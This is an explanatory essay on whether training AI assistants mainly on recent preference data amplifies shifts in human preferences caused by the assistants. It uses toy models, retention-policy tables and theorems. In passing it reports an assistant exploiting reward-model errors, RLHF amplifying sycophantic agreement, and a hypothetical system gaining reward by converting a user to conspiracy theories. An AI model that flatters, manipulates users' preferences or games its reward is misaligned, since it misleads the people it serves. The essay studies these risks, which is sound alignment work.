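# Whether discarding old preference data amplifies AI-induced shifts in human preferences

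## Preference data, retraining, and what discarding means

Human judgments shape much of how AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude respond. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and developers train the assistant to write more answers like the marked ones. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the records of these choices are called preference data. Developers keep collecting these records after an assistant is in use, and as new ones arrive, they often give older ones less weight in training or leave them out.

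Discarding old preference data is harmless if the assistant has no effect on what people prefer. If the assistant does affect preferences, recent judgments reflect the change, and a new assistant trained mainly on those judgments learns the changed preferences. The new assistant may then push people further in the same direction, without the older data that might have limited the shift.

### From judgments to an assistant

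A rater is anyone whose judgment enters the preference data. Most are paid annotators, though some apps also show ordinary users two answers and ask them to choose. For Llama 2, Meta's family of models, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and noted how much better their choice was. Meta gathered about 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

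Training needs far more scores than people can supply by hand, so developers fit a reward model to the judgments. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets it out, the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

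$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores.

Suppose someone asks whether to repair an old car or replace it. Answer A goes through the costs and says it depends on the mileage. Answer B says to replace it. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. During fitting, each recorded judgment adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Minimizing the total penalty adjusts the scores so that the predicted percentages fit the proportions in the records.

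From then on, the reward model stands in for the raters. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the assistant for moving too far from a reference model, usually the assistant as it was before this stage, because the scores become unreliable for answers unlike those the raters saw.

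*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the assistant is to write it than the reference model is. Training then uses the same Bradley–Terry formula to raise the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

In each round, developers deploy a model, collect judgments on its answers and train again. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters.

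### The missing date

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for when a judgment was made. Fitting one set of scores to a whole dataset therefore assumes stationarity, meaning that every judgment comes from a single, unchanging set of preferences. The assumption is convenient, though few would defend it as literally true. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that DPO makes the same assumption, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find it throughout existing alignment methods.

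In the car example, suppose 80 of 100 raters chose the careful answer A in an early round, but only 40 of 100 chose it in a late one. A reward model puts A ahead by 1.39 points if it is fitted to the early batch, and behind by 0.41 if it is fitted to the late batch. If it is fitted to both (120 choices out of 200), it puts A ahead by 0.41, which describes neither group of raters because the fit treats a change over time as noise. A developer who pools the data therefore gets an assistant that leans toward laying out the costs, while a developer who uses only the late batch gets one that leans toward telling people to replace the car. Which developer has made a mistake depends on why fewer raters chose A in the late round, and the records don't include the reason.

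### Four retention policies

A retention policy is the rule for how much weight judgments of each age get in training. Four are enough to frame the question.

Under *latest only*, the newest batch gets all the training weight. Under *all equal*, every judgment gets the same weight whatever its age. *Discounted by age* lies between these two. Son and colleagues multiply each judgment's contribution by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $T$ is the current round, $t$ is the round of the judgment and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A judgment one round old keeps full weight, and each further round multiplies its weight by $\gamma$. The last policy, *fixed share for the earliest*, always reserves some fraction of the training weight for the first judgments, however many arrive later. Earlier data with a guaranteed share are called an anchor.

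For illustration, the table assumes twenty batches of equal size, a discount of $\gamma = 0.8$, and an anchor of 20% with the other 80% going to the newest batch. Each entry is the share of total training weight on a batch of the given age.

| Retention policy | One round old | Five rounds old | Twenty rounds old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Discounted by age | 20.2% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
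| All equal | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Fixed share for the earliest | 80% | 0% | 20% |

By round forty, the first batch's share has fallen to 2.5% under equal weighting and to about 0.003% under the discount, while the anchor's share is still 20%. A developer who never deletes data can therefore still end up giving early judgments very little weight, and the difference between keeping all the data and keeping an anchor grows with every round.

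A running average also discounts data by age. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate assistants whose estimate of a user's values moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward the user's current values at each step, which is the same as discounting with $\gamma = 1-\lambda$. They have the opposite concern, that an assistant that updates slowly keeps pulling people back toward values they would otherwise have left behind. This can cause lock-in, where values stay fixed because the AI system keeps reinforcing them.

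A developer can discard old preference data in one part of a training pipeline and keep it in another. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data it had but used only the latest batches for DPO, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Discarded data can also still influence a new assistant. Traces of earlier judgments may survive if the new assistant starts from the old one's parameters, but they mostly won't if it starts again from the same base model.

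The useful data for this question are pre-deployment data, collected before the assistant, or one like it, could have influenced the raters. If a company began collecting in 2025, even its earliest batch came after many of its raters had been around chatbots for two years.

### The suspected loop

The suspicion about discarding comes down to four steps.

1. The assistant influences people. It tends to give brisk verdicts, say, and its users get used to them.
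2. Those people judge answers differently. As raters, they now find the careful answer about the car long-winded.
3. Recent judgments dominate training, because the older ones have little or no weight.
4. The next assistant goes further. It is brisker than the last, and its users start from where the previous round left them.

If this repeats, with each round's shift becoming the starting point for the next, the drift is a ratchet.

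Step 4 is the most questionable, because if people move toward the assistant and the assistant moves toward people, the two might simply meet in the middle and stop. For the shift to continue, something has to move the assistant *past* its users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the loop in which selection is a possible mechanism, with no intent needed on either side. In each round, the model produces several candidate outputs, users keep the one they like best, and the next model trains on what they kept. The kept outputs lean further in the users' favoured direction than the model's average output does, so retraining moves the average that way. The users' preferences then drift toward the new average.

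Carroll and colleagues describe a stronger case, in which training actively rewards influence. In their toy example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences. Once he believes the theories, each further exposure is worth +100. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment scores highest by converting him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. The four-step loop can run without this incentive, but the incentive would make step 1 worse.

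Two other loops can look similar from outside. In one, text from earlier versions of a model gets into the training data of later versions, and the quality and variety of outputs can decline even if the humans don't change. Wei and colleagues note that earlier work on these loops, including work where people select the outputs, largely kept people's preferences fixed. One way to distinguish this loop from the suspected one is to hold raters' preferences constant, which stops the suspected loop but not necessarily this one.

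A model can also exploit errors in its reward model, as version 12 of Meta's chat model did. In 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's answers above the previous version's. For successful versions, that figure had stayed between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testing, version 12's figure was 43.7%. When Nie and colleagues tested it on users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The reward model had misjudged users' preferences, and training had led the chat model to exploit those errors. Nothing in these results suggests that the preferences themselves had changed.

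Fresh data should reduce this kind of exploitation but contribute to the suspected loop. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF with a known "true" reward and found that exploitation diminished from one round to the next as the reward models came closer to that reward, with the gains levelling off after three rounds. In the suspected loop, new judgments bring the shift into the training data, so a reward model that tracks current raters perfectly also reproduces the shift in full. *Controllable AI* (2026) lists two ways a learned reward can fail, going stale and being open to exploitation, and the suspected loop is neither.

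### Ordinary reasons for dropping old data

None of this makes developers careless for discarding. They have good reasons, most of which have nothing to do with changing tastes.

The most obvious reason to discard old judgments is that they compare answers from outdated models. As an assistant improves, its answers stop resembling the ones that raters saw, and *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly unless it sees samples from the latest version. Lambert calls the use of data from the current family of models an important assumption of the whole process, but admits that the need for it "is not well documented". In machine translation, *StalePO* (2026) examines corrections that human editors made to an earlier system's translations. The corrected versions are typically worse than the current system's unaided translations on most dimensions of quality and better on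 a few, so a model that learned to imitate them would mostly get worse.

Instructions to raters also change. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that some annotators ranking replies to requests about self-harm had favoured those with a US hotline number, which would not help people in other countries. Fixing such problems often means relabelling the data or collecting more. Meta changed its questions for annotators in response to user feedback, new features and failures the team had noticed. An old label may therefore be accurate under the instructions the rater was given but not under the current ones.

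Relabelling old pairs under new instructions keeps them useful for many purposes, but today's raters supply the new labels, so the labels reflect today's preferences. A 2021 dataset relabelled this way no longer records preferences from before deployment.

Lambert estimates that a small six-week contract to collect preference data costs around $500,000, but still expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. By contrast, the translation firms in *StalePO* keep old corrections because they can't afford new ones each time the model changes.

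Changed norms are another reason to discard old data, but this reason is harder to separate from the loop. Son and colleagues mention new information, a different mix of people answering, and cultural trends as causes of drift. If medical advice has changed since 2022, nobody wants an assistant that averages the old advice and the new. In their set-up, though, the drift comes from outside, and the trained model doesn't affect it. An age discount reduces the weight of older data whether the shift came from new evidence or from the last assistant.

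### The question in testable form

An AI-induced shift is a change in people's preferences that would not have happened without the assistant. Nobody can observe what those preferences would have been otherwise, so *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares preferences under a given system with their expected course under a baseline. It notes that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for an educational assistant it might be a human tutor.

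Testing the claim about discarding takes a second comparison, with an assistant whose training data never changed:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{long-run AI-induced shift under a given retention policy}}{\text{long-run AI-induced shift if the training data had stayed fixed}}$$

In the car example, 80% of people favour the careful answer at the start. Suppose that without an assistant, this figure would fall to 75% for outside reasons. If developers keep retraining the assistant on the first batch of preference data, the figure settles at 65%, an AI-induced shift of 10 points. If they retrain only on the latest batch, it settles at 40%, a shift of 35 points. The amplification is the ratio of these two shifts, 3.5. Both shifts are measured from 75%, so they exclude the five-point drop that would have happened anyway.

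The claim is that latest-only training produces an amplification well above 1 and that an anchor lowers it. An amplification of 1 would mean that discarding old data adds nothing to the long-run shift, however much the assistant changes people.

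## A simple model of the feedback loop, with numbers

The suspected loop could keep growing or level off, depending on how strongly the assistant influences people, how far it goes beyond what they asked for, and how long the influence lasts. With a small model, we can vary these one at a time. The model is an original illustration, not a published result, and it uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

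### One round of the loop

The model covers a single preference that varies along a line, such as how much praise people like in comments on their writing. Let $d$ be how far raters' average preference has moved from its value before deployment, so $d$ starts at 0. Let $m$ be the average of $d$ across the judgments in the training data, weighted by the retention policy.

An assistant that copied its training data exactly would act at $m$. This one acts at $m + b$, where $b$ is its overshoot, perhaps slightly more flattery than the raters asked for. People then move a fraction $k$ of the way from where they are toward the assistant. Anything else that changes their preferences during the round goes into $g$:

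$$d_{\text{next}} = d + k(m + b - d) + g$$

The examples below use a pull of $k = 0.1$, an overshoot of $b = 1$ and, for now, $g = 0$. Because $b$ is 1, distances are in units of the overshoot, so $d = 5$ means people have moved five times as far as the assistant goes beyond its training data.

Everyone starts at 0, so the first assistant acts at 1, and people move a tenth of the way there, to 0.1. Under latest-only training, the developer retrains only on these people's new judgments, so the second assistant acts at 1.1. People are again 1 behind it, and they move another 0.1, to 0.2. Each retraining restores the gap to 1, so people move another 0.1 in every later round.

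If the training data had stayed fixed, the assistant would have stayed at 1. People would have closed a tenth of the remaining gap each round and settled at 1 as well. The assistant would still have changed people, but the change would have stopped there.

The pull term has many precedents in research on recommender systems, which choose news or posts for their users. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018) model a news reader whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. The reader's next opinion is a weighted average of their original view, their current view and the position of the latest article. With no weight on the original view, this is the same as the update above. They defend the averaging by citing experiments in which people's opinions moved closer together after a discussion. Wei and colleagues use the same kind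 of update for their users' preferences.

In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), influence depends on the gap between a recommendation and the person's current opinion, so content that matches the opinion doesn't amplify it. The same is true in this model. With $b = 0$ and $g = 0$, people, data and assistant all stay at 0 under every retention policy, however strong the pull is.

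### Where overshoot could come from

Since the drift depends on $b$, it matters whether real assistants overshoot.

One possible source is the raters' own bias toward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) study prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They prove that, under light optimization, training makes the assistant agree more often if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. They also generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

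They then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Considering more candidates increased agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. Overshoot can therefore be positive on some questions and negative on others, and a single $b$ averages over them. In the same experiments, a model agreed with users' errors more often after RLHF than before it, which suggests a positive average, at least for this behaviour.

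Overshoot can happen without flattery, and even with an accurate reward model. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model gives the first answer a slightly higher score, and an assistant that maximizes the score always gives that answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use this example to show why training needs some restraint. They also argue that the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model doesn't remove the bias. In their illustration, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, while a language model favors apples by 90% to 10%.

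An assistant whose outputs had the same distribution as its training data would not overshoot on average. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto) finds that this similarity is closely linked to how much a model amplifies bias when its outputs become training data.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured both overshoot and pull. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and said whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65.3% of the time, an overshoot of about 12 percentage points. When other people learned from the participants' answers instead, they chose it 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the original participants.

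New participants then did the task while seeing the network's answers. The share of their first responses that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% beforehand to an average of 56.3%, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They moved about 40% of the way to the network's rate on average and 75% by the end, so the pull over one session was several times the 0.1 assumed here. However, these were snap judgments about faces, and the network was still giving its answers when the experimenters measured the change. The experiment also covered only one turn of the loop and did not retrain the network on the second group's answers.

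The network's overshoot depended heavily on how noisy its training labels were. The network reproduced a 3-point bias when the labels were otherwise accurate, but classified every group of faces as more sad when the labels were random with the same bias. If preference judgments behave similarly, overshoot should be largest on questions where raters are least consistent.

### Fifty rounds and five hundred

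The table shows how far people have moved under each retention policy. "Earliest" means pre-deployment data, for which $d = 0$.

| Retention policy | After 50 rounds | After 500 rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data never change | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Latest only | 5.0 | 50.0 | None |
| Discounted by 0.9 a round | 3.1 | 26.8 | None |
| All equal | 2.2 | 4.5 | None |
| 20% earliest, 80% newest | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5 |
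| 50% earliest, 50% newest | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% earliest, 80% spread equally over all batches | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5 |

The shift with fixed training data settles at 1, so the limits in the last column are also the amplifications. Latest-only training has no finite amplification in this version of the model. The amplification is 5 with a 20% anchor and 2 with a 50% anchor.

The anchor's limit is easy to derive. With a 20% share for pre-deployment data and the rest for the newest batch, $m$ is $0.8d$, and the assistant acts at $0.8d + 1$. When people reach 5, that is also 5, so the assistant no longer pulls them anywhere. For an anchor with share $a$, the limit is $b/a$. The shift after $n$ rounds is

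$$d_n = \frac{b}{a}\left(1-(1-ka)^n\right)$$

Halving the share therefore doubles the eventual shift, and an anchor of 1% would allow a shift of 100.

An age discount has no such stopping point. With a discount of 0.9, the average age of the data, counting the newest batch as zero, settles at nine rounds. If people drift by $v$ each round, the data lag $9v$ behind them on average, which reduces the assistant's lead over people from 1 to $1 - 9v$. The drift is a tenth of that lead, so $v = 0.1(1 - 9v)$, which gives about 0.053 a round, roughly half the speed of latest-only training. A discount of 0.99 gives an average age of 99 rounds and cuts the drift to about an eleventh of the latest-only speed, but never stops it.

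Keeping all the data with equal weight is a stranger case. The average becomes harder to move as batches accumulate, and the $n$th round adds only

$$\frac{1-0.9^n}{n}$$

The first round adds 0.1, the tenth adds 0.065 and the hundredth adds about 0.01. These additions shrink so slowly that their total has no upper limit. The total grows like a logarithm, rising by about 2.3 each time the number of rounds increases tenfold.

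For a long time, keeping all the data with equal weight works better than the 20% anchor. Under equal weighting, the shift doesn't reach 5 until about round 833. By then the first batch has only about 0.1% of the weight, so the rest of the history must be holding the drift back, not the pre-deployment data. The 20% anchor gives its remaining weight to the newest batch, which has shifted most, while equal weighting spreads the weight over hundreds of earlier batches.

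The last row of the table combines the two policies. A developer reserves 20% for pre-deployment data and spreads the other 80% equally over every batch. The limit is still 5, but the drift would take more than 400,000 rounds to reach even 4.5. In this model, at least, the reserved share sets the limit, and the drift approaches it at a speed that depends on how the developer weights the rest of the data.

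Real training mixtures don't always fit these categories. Meta started the preference data for Llama 2 with 1.5 million comparisons from open sources and kept them in the mixture throughout, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). If each comparison had equal weight, the original set would still have been close to a 50% anchor after Meta added 1.4 million comparisons of its own. But that share wasn't fixed, and it would have kept shrinking if Meta had collected more.

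### How long a round lasts

Fifty rounds could take days or years. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* describes weekly rounds as typical, with paid crowdworkers comparing the new models. At that pace, 50 rounds take about a year and 500 take nearly ten. Nie and colleagues went through their 15 versions of Meta's chat model at about one a month, and at that rate 500 rounds would take more than 40 years.

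At the other end, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to the current version. Cursor can release an improved version every five hours. At that rate, 50 rounds would take about ten days, and 500 would take about three and a half months.

The table does not apply to all three cases, because $k$ depends on how long people spend with each version. Users are unlikely to move a tenth of the way toward a coding model in five hours. A fairer comparison holds the weekly pull at 0.1 and changes only how often the developer retrains. With latest-only training, a developer who retrains every week shifts people by 5.2 in a year. Retraining every four weeks shifts them by about 4.5. Retraining once a year shifts them by only 1, because people catch up with the assistant and then stop shifting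 until the next release. Since people can't move past the assistant, the shift in any one round is never more than the overshoot. Infrequent retraining can therefore slow the shift even when the developer discards all the old data.

### If the influence fades

In the version above, people's preferences stay shifted unless the assistant pulls them back. This is probably too pessimistic, since someone who gets used to lavish praise from an assistant may find it silly after a few weeks without it.

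*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) assumes that when a platform's influence stops, other forces tend to pull people back toward an innate opinion. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) also gives the original opinion a permanent weight, as do Rossi and colleagues. To see the effect in its simplest form, suppose people go back to their original preference before each round, then move a fraction $s$ of the way toward the current assistant:

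$$d_{\text{next}} = s(m + b)$$

With fixed training data, $m$ stays at 0 and people settle at $sb$. With latest-only training, $m$ equals $d$, so people settle where $d = s(d + b)$, which is $sb/(1 - s)$. Dividing the second shift by the first gives the amplification:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

The overshoot $b$ no longer appears in this formula. A larger $b$ moves people further under both policies but doesn't change the ratio between them. The table gives long-run amplifications. The anchored policies again put their remaining weight on the newest batch.

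| Retention policy | $s = 0.1$ | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| All equal | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 20% earliest | 1.09 | 1.67 | 3.57 |
| 50% earliest | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.82 |

When $s$ is 0.1, the choice of policy hardly matters, because discarding everything but the latest batch adds only 11% to an already small shift. When $s$ is 0.9, discarding the older batches makes the eventual shift ten times as large, but even a modest anchor removes most of the increase.

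Keeping all the data leads to the same limit as keeping only the latest batch, because the early judgments eventually carry almost no weight, but it takes much longer. With $s = 0.9$, training on only the latest batch brings people's preferences within 1% of the limit after 50 rounds, while weighting all the data equally brings them only about halfway there after 500. A developer planning for the next few years might reasonably care more about the speed than the limit.

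The shift can also fade gradually, which is a case between this version and the first one. Suppose people still move a fraction $k$ of the way toward the assistant each round, but also lose a fraction $r$ of their existing shift. Latest-only training then has an amplification of $1 + k/r$, which is the earlier formula with $s = k/(k + r)$. If $k$ is 0.1, losing half the shift each round gives an amplification of 1.2, and losing 1% gives 11. If none of the shift fades ($r = 0$), the drift has no limit.

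A strong influence that wears off quickly can therefore be less of a problem for retraining than a weak one that lasts. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves a related result about beliefs, which is that they lock in when the feedback loop is self-amplifying but not when it is self-diminishing. Which kind of loop a real assistant creates depends on how long its influence lasts, and that can be measured in experiments on people but not derived from the model.

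### When people change for other reasons

Now suppose the assistant doesn't overshoot, but people's preferences are changing for reasons unrelated to it, such as new information. In the first version of the model, where shifts last, we can represent this with $b = 0$ and $g = 0.05$.

Without an assistant, people's preferences would move by 2.5 over 50 rounds. They also move by 2.5 with an assistant trained only on the latest judgments, because its recommendations always match people's current preferences. They move by only about 1.6 with the 20% anchor, and by about 1.1 when all data is kept at equal weight, because the assistant keeps recommending what people used to want, which slows the change. The anchor has therefore caused an AI-induced shift of about −0.9, the difference between 1.6 and 2.5.

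Preferences change on timescales that matter to developers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) collected people's moral judgments over several sessions, trained models on each participant's answers, and tested models from one session on the same person's later sessions. In three of four settings, the models got worse over time for some participants. An anchor has a drawback for people like these, although some of their apparent change may be noise.

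The trouble is that a developer can't confine the anchor to one kind of change. Rearranging the update equation shows why:

$$d_{\text{next}} = d + k(m - d) + (kb + g)$$

The overshoot and the outside change enter the model only through the sum $kb + g$. This sum is 0.1 if the assistant overshoots by 1 and people are otherwise stable, and also if the assistant doesn't overshoot but people are changing by 0.1 a round for good reasons. The records of raters' average preferences would be identical in every round of the two cases, and every retention policy would have the same effect in both.

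An anchor also slows both kinds of change in the same proportion. Suppose half the shift comes from flattery and half from learning. Latest-only training gives a shift of 5 after 50 rounds, 2.5 from each. The 20% anchor reduces the total to about 3.2, or 1.6 from each, so it prevents about a third of the learning along with about a third of the flattery-driven change.

Reducing the overshoot doesn't have this drawback. If $b$ is 0, latest-only training follows people's preferences and adds no shift of its own. Shapira and colleagues propose a correction of this kind, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty keeps agreement from rising above its level before training while changing the result of training as little as possible.

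The method needs to detect agreement reliably, which its developers admit is difficult when an answer supports a view through selective framing without stating it. It also needs someone to decide which beliefs are false. That may be possible for arithmetic, but identifying false beliefs doesn't help much in deciding how much praise people should want.

Two further measurements could distinguish the cases that look the same in the preference records. A developer could compare the assistant's behaviour with the judgments used to train it, which would show any overshoot directly. The developer could also track the preferences of people who don't use the assistant, since outside change should affect them too. Both measurements require information that a retention policy doesn't provide.

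### What the model leaves out

Assuming a constant overshoot is convenient, but it may make anchors look more dependable than they are. In the apples-and-oranges illustration from Xiao and colleagues, the model exaggerates an existing majority, and this kind of exaggeration grows as the majority grows.

We can put this into the model by measuring preferences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, which is 0 for an even split. The assistant multiplies the log-odds in its training data by $c$. If $c$ is 1.1 and the pull is still 0.1, latest-only training turns a 70% majority into 80% after 50 rounds and almost 100% after 500. The drift now accelerates on the log-odds scale and goes toward whichever side started ahead, so an evenly split population stays that way.

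An anchor with share $a$ limits this drift only if $c(1-a)$ is below 1. For $c = 1.1$, the share has to exceed about 9%, and a 20% anchor would keep the 70% majority from growing past about 83%. The fruit example's jump from 70% to 90% in one step corresponds to a $c$ of about 2.6, which would require an anchor of more than 61%. An anchor can therefore be too small to limit the drift, which never happens with a constant overshoot. Wei and colleagues' guarantee of a single end point also requires a sufficiently large share of reference data.

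Real overshoot may also be temporary. Suppose one release overshoots by 1 and the developer fixes the problem in the next. In the version where shifts last, latest-only training leaves people's preferences at 0.1 indefinitely, because the new assistant is trained to match the changed preferences. A 20% anchor slowly reverses the shift, reducing it to about 0.04 after another 50 rounds.

People may resist being moved, but not every kind of resistance stops the drift. Wei and colleagues consider a saturating response, in which people move by less than a fixed amount however far away the model is. In the constant-overshoot model, this would slow latest-only drift but not end it, because the gap between people and the assistant stays at 1 and never grows enough to increase resistance. Resistance that grows with distance from people's *original* preferences would work like the fading in the previous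 version and give the drift a limit.

A stronger pull may not always speed up the change, either. When Wei and colleagues trained an image generator on selected outputs, it at first concentrated on one type of image more slowly if preferences moved faster. The simulated users' preferences quickly moved toward the generator's mixed output, which weakened the selection that was driving the concentration. The simple model can't reproduce this, because its overshoot doesn't depend on how clear people's preferences are.

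Because $d$ is an average, it can also stay at 0 while everyone changes, if half the users come to want more praise and half come to want less. The people who supply the judgments may not be the people who use the assistant most. If paid annotators hardly use it, their judgments barely shift, and retraining on them adds little to the shift among users. Judgments from users would bring more of the shift into the data. They might also raise the overshoot, since Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

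Many people use more than one assistant. If two assistants have equal influence on the same raters and the same overshoot of 1, but one is trained only on the latest judgments and the other has a 20% anchor, their average position is $0.9d + 1$. Together they act like a single assistant with a 10% anchor, and the shift ends at 10. One developer's decision to keep old data therefore limits the shift even though the other discards it, but the limit is twice what it would be if raters used only the anchored assistant.

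## What theorems about retraining loops establish

The model in the previous section is simple enough to solve by hand, so some of its behaviour may come from its simplifications. Researchers have proved theorems about much broader classes of retraining loop, but most of these concern related problems, such as credit scoring or models trained on their own text. Most also hold something fixed that would change in the suspected loop between AI and human preferences.

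### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions performative. Its framework covers models that change the data their developers collect next, including an assistant that influences its raters.

Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that people produce while a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Latest-only training is then

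$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L\big(\theta',\, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{now}})\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, the average penalty for a model's wrong predictions on a given set of data. In words, the developer picks the parameters with the lowest loss on the data that the current model gave rise to.

This process can settle at a *stable point*, a model that already fits the data it gives rise to, so retraining returns the same model. An *optimal point* is a model with the lowest possible loss once we count its effect on the data. The two usually differ.

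Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the true chance of heads is 70% when the prediction is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point added to the prediction. A model trained on the 70% coin predicts 70%, which raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining moves the prediction to 74%, which raises the true chance to 74.8%. The process settles at the stable point, 75%, where the prediction equals the true chance.

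The optimal model predicts heads with a probability of about 83%, but the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The model still has a lower average squared error than the stable model (0.183 against 0.188), because its prediction moves the coin's odds further from even, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

The word "optimal" is therefore misleading when the coin stands for people's choices. The optimal model gains accuracy by making people more predictable, much as the system in Carroll and colleagues' example gains reward by converting Bob to conspiracy theories. Latest-only training doesn't optimize for such gains, since it treats each batch of data as given. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the two points lie close together when people respond only weakly to the model.

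Latest-only training also amplifies the coin's shift. If the training data never change, the prediction stays at 70% and the coin at 74%, a shift of 4 points. Latest-only training shifts the coin by 5 points, so the amplification is 1.25. This equals $1/(1-0.2)$, the same formula as in the earlier model when people return to their original preferences before each round.

### When retraining converges

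Whether retraining settles depends on three numbers.

- $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- $\beta$ is how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.
- $\gamma$ is how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, at a minimum.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model.

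When two different models are retrained, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the gap between the models. Refitting then produces a new gap at most $\beta/\gamma$ times the difference in the data. Each round therefore multiplies the gap by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, and if this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from every starting point. In the coin example, the factor is 0.2, so the prediction's distance from 75% falls from 5 percentage points to 1 and then to 0.2.

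Retraining can fail to converge if the factor reaches 1, or if the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more and 1 if it predicts less, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

Convergence means that the shift in raters' preferences has a limit, but that limit may be far from where they started, so it offers only partial reassurance to a developer worried about the shift. For example, a loop like the coin's with a factor of 0.9 would satisfy the theorem and have an amplification of 10.

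### What older snapshots add

Perdomo and colleagues study a developer who trains only on the latest data. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, let the developer mix in data from earlier rounds, which they call snapshots. They measure the strength of the feedback somewhat differently, but latest-only training again converges if the strength is below 1 and can fail above it. They prove that training on the average of the last two snapshots converges if the strength is below $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.155. They also have results for longer averages, but two snapshots give the best guarantee so far.

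Starting from real credit records, they also simulated a lender whose applicants change their details after a rejection. They measured how much a model's loss changed once applicants had responded to it. Training on two snapshots instead of one nearly halved this change, especially in early rounds. Longer windows reduced it further, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem in which no weighting of past snapshots can bring the per-round factor below half of $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which limits how much old snapshots can speed up convergence.

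The direction in which people respond also matters. Suppose the assistant's position is a single number, the stable point is 0, and people react *against* the assistant, so that the data land at −1.1 times its position. If the assistant starts at 1, latest-only training moves it to −1.1, 1.21 and −1.33, swinging wider each time. If the last two snapshots are averaged, the positions are 1, −1.1, 0.06, 0.57 and −0.35, and the swings die away because data from opposite sides partly cancel.

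Now suppose people move *with* the assistant, so that the data land at +1.1 times its position. Latest-only training gives 1, 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, while averaging gives 1, 1.1, 1.16 and 1.24. Averaging is slower, but under both methods the assistant moves away from 0 until it settles at whatever limit the problem imposes. In the suspected loop, people also move toward the assistant, so averaging recent snapshots would delay the shift but not prevent it.

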